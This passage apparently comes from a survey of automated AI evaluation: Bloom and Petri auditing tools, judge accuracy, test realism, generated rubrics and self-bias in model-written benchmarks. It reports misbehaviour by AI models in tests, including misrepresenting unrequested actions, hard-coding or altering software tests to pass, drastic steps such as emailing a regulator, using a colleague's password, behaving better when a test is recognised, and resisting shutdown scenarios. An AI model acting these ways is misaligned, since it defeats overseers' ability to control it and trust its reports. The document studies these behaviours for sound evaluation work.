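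The elicitation rate leaves out milder behaviour that scores below the threshold. An agent that scores 6 in every run has a rate of 0%, while one that scores 10 in a fifth of its runs and 1 in the rest has a rate of 20%, despite a lower average score of 2.8. Bloom can also report the average, and it's worth looking at both.

Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, with three sets of 100 runs for each model and behaviour. Designing and generating the tests took a few days. One of the behaviours was delusional sycophancy, such as encouraging a user who believes he can talk to his pet by telepathy. According to Anthropic's announcement of Bloom, the elicitation rate was 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

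The rates for self-preferential bias are harder to interpret. These tests ask a model to pick the best of several items, such as research abstracts, one of which the model supposedly wrote. In a closer study of four Claude models, Gupta and colleagues counted every choice of the model's own item as bias, whatever reason the model gave. But with three items to choose from, an unbiased model would pick its own a third of the time. If the 16-model benchmark counted choices the same way, much of Claude Opus 4.5's 43% rate could be chance.

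### Exploring with Petri

Bloom measures behaviours that a researcher has already named, while Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is for finding behaviours that nobody has named yet. The researcher writes a short instruction about a situation to explore. According to Anthropic, an auditor model then makes a plan and interacts with the target, and a judge scores the transcript on many dimensions. The auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, or write the beginning of the target's reply.

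This freedom can reveal combinations of behaviours that a test for only one of them might miss. For example, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which Grok 4 took actions that nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned.

But Petri's scores are poor estimates of frequency. Anthropic notes that they depend on how many of the instructions could plausibly bring out a behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. It is also unclear what to count when the auditor goes back in a conversation. Suppose the target remarks that it is in a test, and the auditor goes back and gets a second version without the remark. The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports three figures for such cases. This run would count as 0 if only the last version is used, 1 if a remark in any version is enough,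 and 0.5 if the versions are averaged.

Bloom doesn't backtrack, so each run yields one transcript and one score. Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to find out how widespread it is.

Petri reached version 3.0 in May 2026, when Anthropic handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit organisation, to keep it independent of any AI company. The current version of Bloom, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, uses Petri's auditor to run its conversations. A file called BEHAVIOR.md holds the description of the behaviour and the settings, and users can start from more than 20 ready-made behaviours. The judge still scores the behaviour from 1 to 10, and now also rates how realistic the scenario was and whether the target seemed to notice the test.

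### Does Bloom detect behaviour that is there?

Nobody knows how often an ordinary model truly shows a given behaviour, so Gupta and colleagues created models with known quirks. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 a system prompt that told it, for example, to defend the dignity of inanimate objects or to grow increasingly cheerful as a conversation went on. Bloom ran 50 conversations with the altered model and 50 with the unaltered one, and the researchers repeated this three times. Neither the model that ran the conversations nor the judge could see the system prompt.

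The altered model scored clearly higher for nine of the ten quirks. The table gives approximate elicitation rates for four of them. The ranges cover tests with and without example transcripts.

| Quirk | Unaltered model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Defending inanimate objects | 0% | 68–72% |
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 0% | 43–45% |
| Hard-coding the answers to software tests | 39% | 86–87% |
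| Self-promotion (with examples) | 65% | 57% |

The tenth quirk was self-promotion. When Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that the unaltered model promoted itself about as much as the altered one, which left no difference to detect. This explanation is reasonable, but the scenarios may have contributed. The quirk was a subtle bias in how the model summarised or presented information, but Bloom's own reports describe self-promotion by models that the tester had "explicitly prompted" or had asked to compare themselves with human alternatives. Most models would probably respond to such requests by saying something flattering about themselves.

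The other nine results are encouraging, but the test was easy because the hidden instruction used the same description of the behaviour as Bloom's seed. The altered models therefore showed exactly the behaviour Bloom was testing for. A tendency a model picks up by accident in training may take a form nobody has described.

The experiment also shows that a model can have a strong tendency towards a behaviour but show it in only a small share of test runs. One altered model was instructed never to express worry about AI safety to anyone who claimed to be an Anthropic researcher. In one set of tests, only 24% of its runs scored 7 or more. Either the model often ignored its instructions or the scenarios often failed to bring out the behaviour.

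To test the judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 models score the same ones. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.86. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75, GPT-5 0.47 and o4-mini 0.27. With so few transcripts, the true correlation for Opus could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the two Claude models probably did best partly because the team had refined the judge's prompts in response to those models' mistakes. GPT-5 might do much better with prompts refined in response to its own. The 0.86 therefore applies only to one model with one set of prompts, and a developer who switches to another judge has to check it again.

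Even a perfect rank correlation would not guarantee the right elicitation rate. A judge that scored every transcript one point too high would still rank them correctly but would push every 6 over the threshold. Gupta and colleagues checked for this by grouping the scores into low, medium and high. Opus and the human scorers agreed best at the two ends, where agreement matters most for a rate based on a threshold.

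### How the choice of generator changes the result

A judge can only score the conversations it gets, and those depend on which model generates the scenarios. Gupta and colleagues asked four models to write 100 scenarios each for a test of political bias. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly wrote questions that ask for an opinion, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly wrote questions about policy. Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a strong Democratic slant. Kimi K2 wrote significantly more with a conservative slant, and almost all of GPT-5's were neutral.

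Smaller changes had similar effects. Adding two charged example questions made the generated questions more charged on both sides, while adding access to the two parties' websites made them neutral and focused heavily on policy. A model that shows bias only when a question is charged could therefore look neutral in GPT-5's test and partisan in Grok 4's, although both generators started from the same description.

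The model that conducts the conversation also affects the scores. In another experiment, four models ran the same 50 scenarios for each of three quirks. The model instructed to grow more cheerful scored only about one point higher than the unaltered model when GPT-5 conducted the conversation, but about six points higher with the other three. Testing with GPT-5 alone would therefore have made the quirk seem barely present. However, Gupta and colleagues found GPT-5 particularly good at simulating complex technical environments.

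Comparisons between models should be more reliable than the rates themselves, because every model faces the same generator. But the evidence for stable rankings is weaker than Anthropic's announcement suggests in describing them as largely consistent across settings. In the study of self-preferential bias, Gupta and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and 0.38 when they varied how much the evaluator reasoned. With four models, a W of 0.38 could easily arise by chance. Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every configuration, but the order of the other three changed.

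The number of runs per scenario also affects the result. Skapars and Manino used Bloom to test whether Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, encourages self-harm. The average behaviour score was 23.5% of the maximum with one run per scenario, and 51% when they ran each scenario eight times and kept the highest score. The single-run average is closer to what one conversation in these scenarios would produce, while the highest-of-eight average better indicates what many users would eventually encounter. A report on a rare behaviour needs to specify which one it gives.

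### When the target recognises the test

Simulated situations often look artificial. Souly and colleagues observed that without enough guidance, the auditor in the standard version of Petri invents suspiciously convenient tools, returns obviously fake results and doesn't act like a real user. A capable model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere, which can make it look safer than it is.

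Tests can also overstate how dangerous a model is. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which follows up a security incident at the UK institute, distinguishes awareness of a simulation from awareness of an evaluation. A model that thinks a website is fake may attack it because nothing real is at stake. For most of the models tested, the reasoning in a majority of runs included the question of whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated.

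Souly and colleagues trace an agent's recognition that it is being tested to two sources. Environment-driven awareness comes from flaws in the simulation, such as a hotel database in which every guest has the same surname. Task-driven awareness comes from the request itself. For example, if a manager tells the hotel agent to hide a double charge from a guest, the agent may suspect a test even if the database is convincing.

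One of the two main ways researchers measure whether a target recognises a test is to count how often it mentions one without being asked. This count misses any suspicion that the target doesn't express. In scenarios about sabotaging safety research, Souly and colleagues found unprompted mentions of testing in 36.3% of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched on, and in 17.1% of runs by an early version of Claude Opus 4.5.

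The other measure is the realism win rate. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) defines it as the share of comparisons in which a judge reads a test transcript and a real one and picks the test as the one that seems more real. If the judge can't tell them apart, the rate will be around 50%. This measure shows whether a model can spot a test when asked to look for one, not whether it would do so unprompted.

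### Making scenarios more realistic

Petri 2.0, from January 2026, added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and flags any that look implausible for rewriting. For this version, Anthropic also revised the instructions by hand, adding specific names and places and moving opportunities for bad behaviour to later in the conversation.

Together, the two measures cut remarks about testing by a median of 47.3% on Claude models. The revised instructions alone cut them by 21.7% and the classifier alone by 37.2%. These are relative reductions, so a model that mentioned testing in 20% of transcripts would do so in about 10.5% with both measures. Anthropic expects unspoken suspicion to fall too but has no firm evidence of this.

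Several models also took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative after the changes. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some targets had missed the opportunity, which was now among mundane details, so the drop does not necessarily show better behaviour.

Later methods use more material from real life. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to build on. Meridian Labs' *Dish*, an add-on to Petri, runs the target inside a real coding assistant such as Claude Code, with that assistant's own instructions and tools. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests Dish along with a method called critique refinement. In the main version of critique refinement, the auditor drafts four possible actions at each step, a copy of the target points out what makes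 each look like a test, and the auditor revises them. The copy then picks the most realistic one.

The newest method, from November 2026, starts from real coding sessions and tests whether agents do more than the user wants. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut the sessions off partway and had an auditor continue them for up to three exchanges. In one situation, the agent can't publish its changes with its own password but finds a colleague's in a nearby file.

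| Method | Target | Realism win rate without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real prompts, tools and code (Kissane and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6% | 32.8% |
| Critique refinement (Ahlqvist and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Critique refinement (Ahlqvist and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| Dish (Ahlqvist and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% |
| Dish (Ahlqvist and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% |
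| Continuing a real session (Lim and Neo) | Three models | 29% | 42% |

The studies used different judges and different real transcripts, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. Opus 4.8 still recognised nearly all the tests, which suggests that these methods help less with stronger models.

Lim and Neo's result looks the best because the original, entirely real sessions scored only 43%. But the judge read each transcript from the beginning, including the real part, which may hide weaknesses in the continuation. The comparison also rests on just ten sessions. Their other finding is based on 900 continued sessions, in which no target stated that it was in a test and only five transcripts contained a hint of suspicion. The rate of suspicion was similar in untouched real sessions, at one in 100.

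Realism matters most if it changes what the target does, and studies differ on whether it does. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 altered a software test in order to pass it, a form of reward hacking. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that realism changed the kind of misbehaviour. In ordinary Petri tests, the harmful purpose was often obvious and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the more realistic tests, the harm was part of routine work, and the model often went along with it even after identifying the problem in its reasoning.

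GPT-5.5 went in the other direction. Much of its worrying behaviour in the ordinary tests was drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, in extreme situations that the realistic tests no longer created. Part of the change may also come from tests drifting off their subject. The match between GPT-5.5's tests and their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Critique refinement also gives the target some influence over its own test, because a copy of the target chooses what the auditor does next. If the target tends to conceal a behaviour, the copy could steer the auditor away from it. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they didn't investigate it.

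None of these methods can make an improbable task look ordinary. Kissane and colleagues tried a scenario in which the target learns it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. Even with real prompts and tools, the win rate stayed near 0%. Rewriting the instructions raised it to 15.0%, and combining both raised it to 19.3%. Souly and colleagues' improved version of Petri had a similar limit. On everyday coding tasks, the best model could tell its transcripts from real ones only 62% of the time, but models still recognised the sabotage scenarios.

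Some of this suspicion may not make the test less valid. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with one another, it tended to mistake harmful requests from real users for tests. Souly and colleagues argue that if a request arouses the same suspicion in real use, a model's behaviour in the test is still a fair guide to its behaviour in real use. This argument works for harmful requests that users already make, but it is less reassuring about sabotage inside an AI company, where a model with real access may find many signs that the situation is genuine.

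## Are generated rubrics as good as those experts write?

Generated rubrics are much worse than human-written ones on difficult cases. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,147 pairs of responses to requests in chat, coding, science, safety and instruction following. Judges had to pick the response that people had preferred, as recorded in existing datasets. Each judge worked with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with a human-written rubric, while everything else stayed the same.

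The human writers saw only the request, not the two responses. Two annotators drafted each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts, keeping only the criteria they agreed on. Most finished rubrics have four to six yes/no criteria.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
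| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Models scored 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves, with an average gap of 26. A stronger model did not make up for a poor rubric. On a test where guessing would score 50%, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.4% with its own rubric, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 73.4% with a human-written one.

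### What the models leave out

Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria themselves, using two measures:

$$\text{rubric recall} = \frac{H}{M} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k$$

Here $M$ is the number of criteria in the human rubric, and $H$ is how many of them match at least one generated criterion. $K$ is the number of generated criteria, and $u_k$ is 1 if generated criterion $k$ matches nothing in the human rubric and 0 otherwise.

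Suppose a generator writes five criteria for the hotel agent: the right reservation, an accurate closing message, a friendly greeting, a quick reply and at least three options. The human rubric contains the first two and a third, consent. Recall is 2/3 and the hallucination rate is 3/5.

Five published methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria the methods generated matched none of the human ones. "Hallucination" is a harsh word for these unmatched criteria, since a criterion such as a quick reply can be reasonable even if the annotators left it out. Two experts working separately would not write exactly the same criteria either, so 100% recall is not a realistic standard.

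The models mostly missed requirements that a request implies but doesn't state, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people, or avoiding jargon when explaining blockchain to someone's grandparents. One user asked for code that converts SQL queries to MongoDB and handles "all the cases". The human rubric required the response to admit that this is unrealistic. The generated rubric treated "all cases" as a requirement and asked for particular software libraries, so it favoured a partial converter that claimed to be complete over an honest response that covered less.

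Another user asked what 120,000 would earn over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric gave credit for asking for the rate, while the generated one gave credit for assuming 3% and calculating the answer. A rubric with the same flaw would reward an AI agent for guessing a traveller's dates and booking a hotel without asking.

Accuracy fell most on safety. Gemini 3 Flash picked the right response in only 25% to 29% of the safety pairs when it used rubrics it wrote itself, compared with about 90% when it used human rubrics, which specified when to refuse. There were only about 80 safety pairs, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

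### What extra computation changed

Generating more rubrics for each request hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Asking the models to revise their rubrics changed accuracy by one percentage point or less.

More human criteria did help. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two criteria from the human rubric and 85.3% with up to eight. Zhang and colleagues conclude that computation can't close the gap, but they tried only resampling and revision, which give the generator no new information.

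### Does the gap hold for ordinary work?

Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose hard pairs, so the 26-point gap does not estimate how much experts would add on typical requests. They kept a pair if the request was complex, or if the worse response was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, better formatted or more confident in tone. They also kept pairs on which judge models had made at least two reasoning errors. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-4o-mini did worse than guessing, which suggests that the appearance of the worse responses misled them.

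*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B as a judge on three benchmarks that are more ordinary. The judge averaged 87.0% accuracy without a rubric and 78.5% with rubrics it wrote itself. The study had no human rubrics for these benchmarks, so the size of the gap between human and generated rubrics there is unknown. But an expert's rubric has much less room to improve a judge that is already right 87% of the time without one.

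RubricBench also tests single responses, not agent traces. The gap could be smaller for agents, because their instructions often state the rules that matter, or larger, because agents can do harm in ways nobody thought to forbid.

Judges also made mistakes when using human-written rubrics. In one case, the rubric required complete code. The judge noted that one response lacked it, but chose that response anyway because it explained the problem better. A better rubric won't fix this kind of mistake, but disqualifying responses that fail the essential criterion might.

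### When a rubric is worse than none

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* that a carelessly generated rubric can do harm. They used 350 difficult response pairs from JudgeBench and about 10,000 from PPE, a set of human preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. The same model wrote the rubrics and judged the responses.

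| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written after seeing sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Refined repeatedly | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points in all four tests. Sun and colleagues suggest that such rubrics replace the judge's overall impression, which is often sound, with criteria that are no more precise. Ties may also explain why GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 50%. A response wins only if its total is strictly higher, and both responses tend to get the same marks on vague criteria. If ties counted as errors, some of the drop came from tied scores rather than from picking the worse response.

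Showing the rubric generator eight sample responses removed most of the harm, but the resulting rubrics beat having no rubric in only one of the four tests. The refined version did better in all four. It splits any criterion that more than two of the eight samples satisfy, discards criteria that overlap or favour a weaker model, and adjusts the weights so that related criteria don't count twice.

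Shen and colleagues justify these steps with a bound on the judge's errors. In simplified form, it is

$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right)$$

where $w$ holds the weights, $\mu$ holds each criterion's tendency to favour the better response, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the criteria err and how far their errors coincide. Four equally good criteria with independent errors make the fraction four times as large as one criterion does. Four copies of the same criterion leave it unchanged. A criterion that has nothing to do with quality adds only to the denominator, so it makes the bound worse.

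The gains may not carry over to other tests. When Sun and colleagues ran their own version of this refinement on RubricBench, it scored 57.6%, slightly less than the 59.0% scored with simple rubrics the judge wrote itself.

### Eight ways a rubric can fail

Accuracy figures show that a rubric is poor but not what is wrong with it. For *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) had three experts criticise 85 rubrics and sort the faults until no new kinds appeared, which left eight kinds of fault. The table gives the share of rubrics with each kind, with examples adapted to the hotel agent.

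| Fault | Example | Human-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective: uses a vague term with no objective anchor | "The agent is helpful" | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic: bundles several requirements | "Books the right room and gets consent" | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Ungrounded: needs facts that the rubric doesn't supply | "The price is below the city average" | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid: tests the wrong thing or is too strict | "Searches by district first" | 63.2% | 20.0% |
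| Missing criteria: omits an expected requirement | Nothing about consent | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Redundant: scores one requirement twice | "Within budget" and "no more than €150" | 26.3% | 23.3% |
| Low signal: gives good and bad work similar scores | "Replies to the traveller" | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Hackable: allows a top score without better work | A point for each mention of the price | 0.0% | 13.3% |

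Nearly two thirds of the human rubrics were misaligned or too rigid, about three times the rate for generated rubrics. But the percentages are consistent with samples of only 19 human and 30 generated rubrics, so the smaller differences mean little. The two groups also came from different datasets with different tasks, which could explain some of the larger differences.

Rubrics had only slightly more faults when the judge disagreed with human preferences (3.66 on average) than when it agreed (3.15). Some faults presumably matter much more than others. For example, omitting a criterion about consent is worse than including a redundant one about price.

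Qi and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 look for the faults. It did best on subjective wording, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed faults and false alarms) of 0.86, but this fault is so common that flagging every rubric would score about 0.85. GPT-5.2 scored zero on hackable rubrics.

Experts can get the weights wrong too. A later version of the RIFT paper compared the weights in human-written rubrics with a panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. In ten of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, criteria the panel rated less necessary tended to carry more weight.

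Rubrics may also be the wrong way to score some work, whoever writes them. Chen and colleagues' survey cites JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks on which rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.150 with the true order of quality, while comparing responses in pairs gave a correlation of 0.908.

### Consistent within a model, different between models

In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had language models write criteria and then score text with them, a test they call GER-Eval. Each model applied its own criteria fairly consistently, but the criteria and scores differed between models. GPT-4o agreed with other models more than open models such as Llama did. Scoring became less reliable on factual tasks, where a wrong answer may be well written.

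A developer who generates a rubric with one model and judges with another therefore can't assume that both apply "clear" or "complete" in the same way. Repeating the test with the first model won't reveal the problem, because that model will probably apply the terms consistently.

Agreement between judge models doesn't prove that a rubric is good. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), three judges scored work by 32 models on 100 tasks. They ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99) but agreed less about individual responses (0.72). Sharing a rubric's structure accounted for 62% of their total agreement, so much of it may come from looking at the same headings. Adding domain knowledge to the rubrics raised agreement by 22% in education and 27% in academic work, but lowered it on subjective subjects, where reasonable judges can differ.

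### Borrowing rubrics from similar requests

One way to supply such knowledge is to show the generator rubrics that experts wrote for similar requests. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested this on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. For each new conversation, the system finds the 20 most similar ones and gives their rubrics to the generator, a small model called Qwen3-14B.

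The researchers scored 300 physician-written answers, one per conversation, with both generated and physician rubrics. Without examples, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.426. Random examples raised it to 0.466 and similar ones to 0.545. The share of physician criteria missing from the generated rubrics fell from 56% to 41%, though the generated rubrics also became more repetitive.

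In one conversation, a woman is in labour at a rural health post that cannot perform surgery. The physicians' rubric rewards practical advice, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord slips out before the baby, and penalises suggesting manoeuvres that she can't perform on herself. The rubric generated without examples has only general criteria about warning signs and a quick transfer.

It also has a more basic fault, which Dhole and Agichtein don't discuss. Five of its ten criteria describe good behaviour but carry negative points. One deducts four points from a response that "does not downplay the urgency" of complications. The positive and negative points both add up to 17, so a response that did everything on the list would score zero. The rubric written with similar examples has this fault in only one of its 12 criteria. Some of the benefit of examples may therefore come from showing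 the generator how the points work, not from medical knowledge.

### Learning criteria from preferences

Sun and colleagues' system, Support Vector Rubrics, came closest to human rubrics on RubricBench. It learns from pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. A model proposes criteria that separate the two, and the system collects them in a bank of about 1,000. To find more criteria, it looks for pairs that it still gets wrong or barely gets right, and has a model write tempting but inferior responses. For each new prompt, it selects six criteria from the bank and applies learned weights.

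GPT-OSS-120B, used as the judge, scored 82.8% on RubricBench with the system's rubrics, 83.1% with human rubrics and 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself. The system's result depended heavily on the weights, and accuracy fell to 64.3% when the six criteria were weighted equally.

This is impressive, but the comparison isn't equal, because the system had training that the human rubric writers did not. It trained on 36,591 labelled pairs from HelpSteer3, one of the datasets from which RubricBench took its pairs. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the system could still learn what the people who labelled that dataset tend to prefer. On the more ordinary benchmarks, the system scored 87.2%, about the same as the judge with no rubric.

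The learned and human rubrics also led to different verdicts on 27% of the pairs, despite their equal accuracy. When one user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, the learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions, while the human rubric correctly required the rewritten text. On safety, the learned criteria were still well behind the human ones, at 83.8% against 92.5%.

### Learning from agreement between rubrics

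Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, tried to improve a generator without human preferences. After initial training on existing rubrics, the generator writes eight rubrics for the same request. A separate model writes a response to satisfy each one, then grades every response with every rubric. The main reward for rubric $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{s_{ij}}{P_j}$$

where $m$ is the number of valid rubrics, $s_{ij}$ is the score that the response written for rubric $i$ gets under rubric $j$, and $P_j$ is the highest score possible under rubric $j$. A narrow rubric leads to a response that does badly under the others, so it earns little.

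The researchers tested the generator on 700 requests in medicine, finance, law and research, each with an expert rubric. They used each rubric to rank responses from eight models. The largest version, with 14 billion parameters, had an average rank correlation of 0.457 with the expert rubrics, slightly above the much larger GPT-5.2 at 0.434. Its rubrics were about twice as long.

Among the three responses that the experts' rubrics scored highest, the best GenRubric model's correlation fell to 0.209, and GPT-5.2's to 0.171. Generated rubrics are therefore much better at separating poor work from good than good work from excellent. The training method also can't add a requirement that all eight rubrics omit, so if none of them mentions consent, an agent response that ignores it can still earn the full reward.

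### Why one fixed list is not enough

*CARMO* (2024) proves that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some true reward function (a rule for how good each response really is) that has no correlation with the rubric's scores. This limits how well one careful list, written by experts and used for every task, could replace generated rubrics.

The idea of the proof, as the survey by Chen and colleagues explains it, is that a finite list can express only a limited family of scoring rules, while quality can vary in unlimited ways. Suppose an agent has $N$ possible runs and a rubric has $n$ criteria. Each criterion is then a list of $N$ marks, one per run. Weighted sums of these lists, plus a constant, fill at most $n+1$ dimensions of an $N$-dimensional space. If $N$ is larger than $n+1$, there is a list $r$, not all zeros, at right angles to all of them:

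$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, c_k(i) = 0 \quad\text{for every criterion } k$$

If $r$ is the true quality of the runs, it has no correlation with any weighted sum of the criteria. For example, a rubric for the hotel agent might check only the reservation and the closing message. If for every run with consent there is another with the same marks but no consent, no choice of weights will make the score correlate with consent.

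The theorem is a reason to write new criteria for each task, because they can capture differences that the old ones missed. But it shows only that a bad case exists, not how common such cases are. Real preferences are not arbitrary, and Sun and colleagues' fixed bank of about 1,000 criteria worked well on RubricBench, although the system selected different criteria from it for each prompt. A short list of criteria may be enough for an agent that only books hotels.

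The theorem also doesn't show that a generator will find the right criteria for a task. In Shen and colleagues' test, GPT-4o wrote a new rubric for every prompt, and its accuracy still fell to 42.9%.

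## Does a generated evaluation favour the model that wrote it?

Generated tests often favour the model that wrote them, especially when that model also does the scoring. This is called self-bias. In the main experiment on it, three models each wrote a translation test and scored the results, and each came first on its own test. The studies of self-bias in test writing cover translations, chat replies and multiple-choice questions. None of them covers agents, though a few studies of model judges do.

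### Three models, three winners

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages: Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish. The prompts varied the topic, style and length. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote the text scored each translation from 1 to 6. The researchers chose languages with little training data because frontier models translate common languages almost perfectly, so bias would be hard to detect.

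For each text, the scores put the three translators in order. Self-bias is a model's average rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other models' benchmarks:

$$\text{bias}(M) = \theta_{M,M} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{O \neq M}\theta_{M,O}$$

Here $\theta_{M,O}$ is the average rank of model $M$ on the benchmark that model $O$ wrote and scored, and $n$ is the number of models. Rank 1 is best, so a negative value means the model favours itself.

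| Translator | Rank on Gemini's benchmark | Rank on GPT's benchmark | Rank on Claude's benchmark | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

Claude's average rank was 1.123 on its own benchmark and (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = 1.673 on the other two, a difference of 1.123 − 1.673 = −0.550. Claude ranked first on its own benchmark but last on both Gemini's and GPT's, so a developer who relied on Claude's benchmark alone would choose the translator that ranked worst on the other two. Each model's benchmark favoured that model in every language, except for Gemini's in Kurdish.

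The formula compares a model's rank on its own benchmark with its average rank on the other models' benchmarks, not with its true rank, and this can exaggerate the bias. Suppose three models are equally good, and each benchmark puts its author first and the other two in random order. Each model then ranks 1 on its own benchmark and 2.5 on average on the others, a self-bias of −1.5. But a fair benchmark would give it an average rank of 2, so its own benchmark raises it by only one place. The rankings still can't all be right about which model translates best in general, because each puts a different model first.

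### Is it the test or the judge?

To separate the two, Xu and colleagues kept the generated texts but scored the translations with MetricX-QE, an independent translation metric. In another condition, the models judged translations of human-written texts from an existing dataset.

| What the model supplied | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judging only, on human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
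| Texts and judging | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

All three models favoured themselves more when they both wrote the texts and judged the translations than when they only wrote the texts. The increase was small for GPT but very large for Claude. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound.

The middle row makes this less certain. Gemini and GPT favoured themselves more when they judged human-written texts than when they both wrote and judged the texts. The researchers say this row is not directly comparable because the texts are different. The figures support using an independent judge, but they also suggest that some bias may remain in the texts.

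### Why a model does well on its own texts

One possible reason is that the models avoided sentences they couldn't translate, since in the main experiment each model had to write a reference translation along with the text. When Gemini wrote Bemba texts with references, the translations had a MetricX score of 2.73 (lower is better), compared with 8.49 when it wrote the texts without references. For GPT and Claude, the difference was small.

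Avoidance can't be the whole explanation, because the bias persisted when the models wrote no references. Claude's bias on Bemba was larger without them, at −0.763 compared with −0.617. Avoidance could still affect an agent test, because a generator that has to supply the correct tool calls for a hotel request may write only requests it knows how to fulfil.

A second possible reason is that each model has a recognisable style. Xu and colleagues measured how much the texts' letter sequences overlapped and found that each model's texts resembled its own texts on other topics more than the other models' texts. A model may translate its usual phrasing more accurately and, as a judge, score it more generously.

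The third proposed reason is that the models' writing lacks variety, which makes that style more pronounced. In Bemba and Aymara, all three models used a narrower range of words than human writers did. Gemini got stuck repeating itself in 22.3% of its texts, and GPT in 5.8%. In one Aymara text, Gemini wrote the same word more than 50 times.

Xu and colleagues argue that a model handles its own repetition better than other models do, but the evidence is weak. Gemini kept the repetition in 90.4% of its translations of its own repetitive Aymara texts, compared with 94.2% for each of the other models. These percentages suggest a difference of only two texts out of 52. Claude had the largest self-bias even though its texts contained no such repetition.

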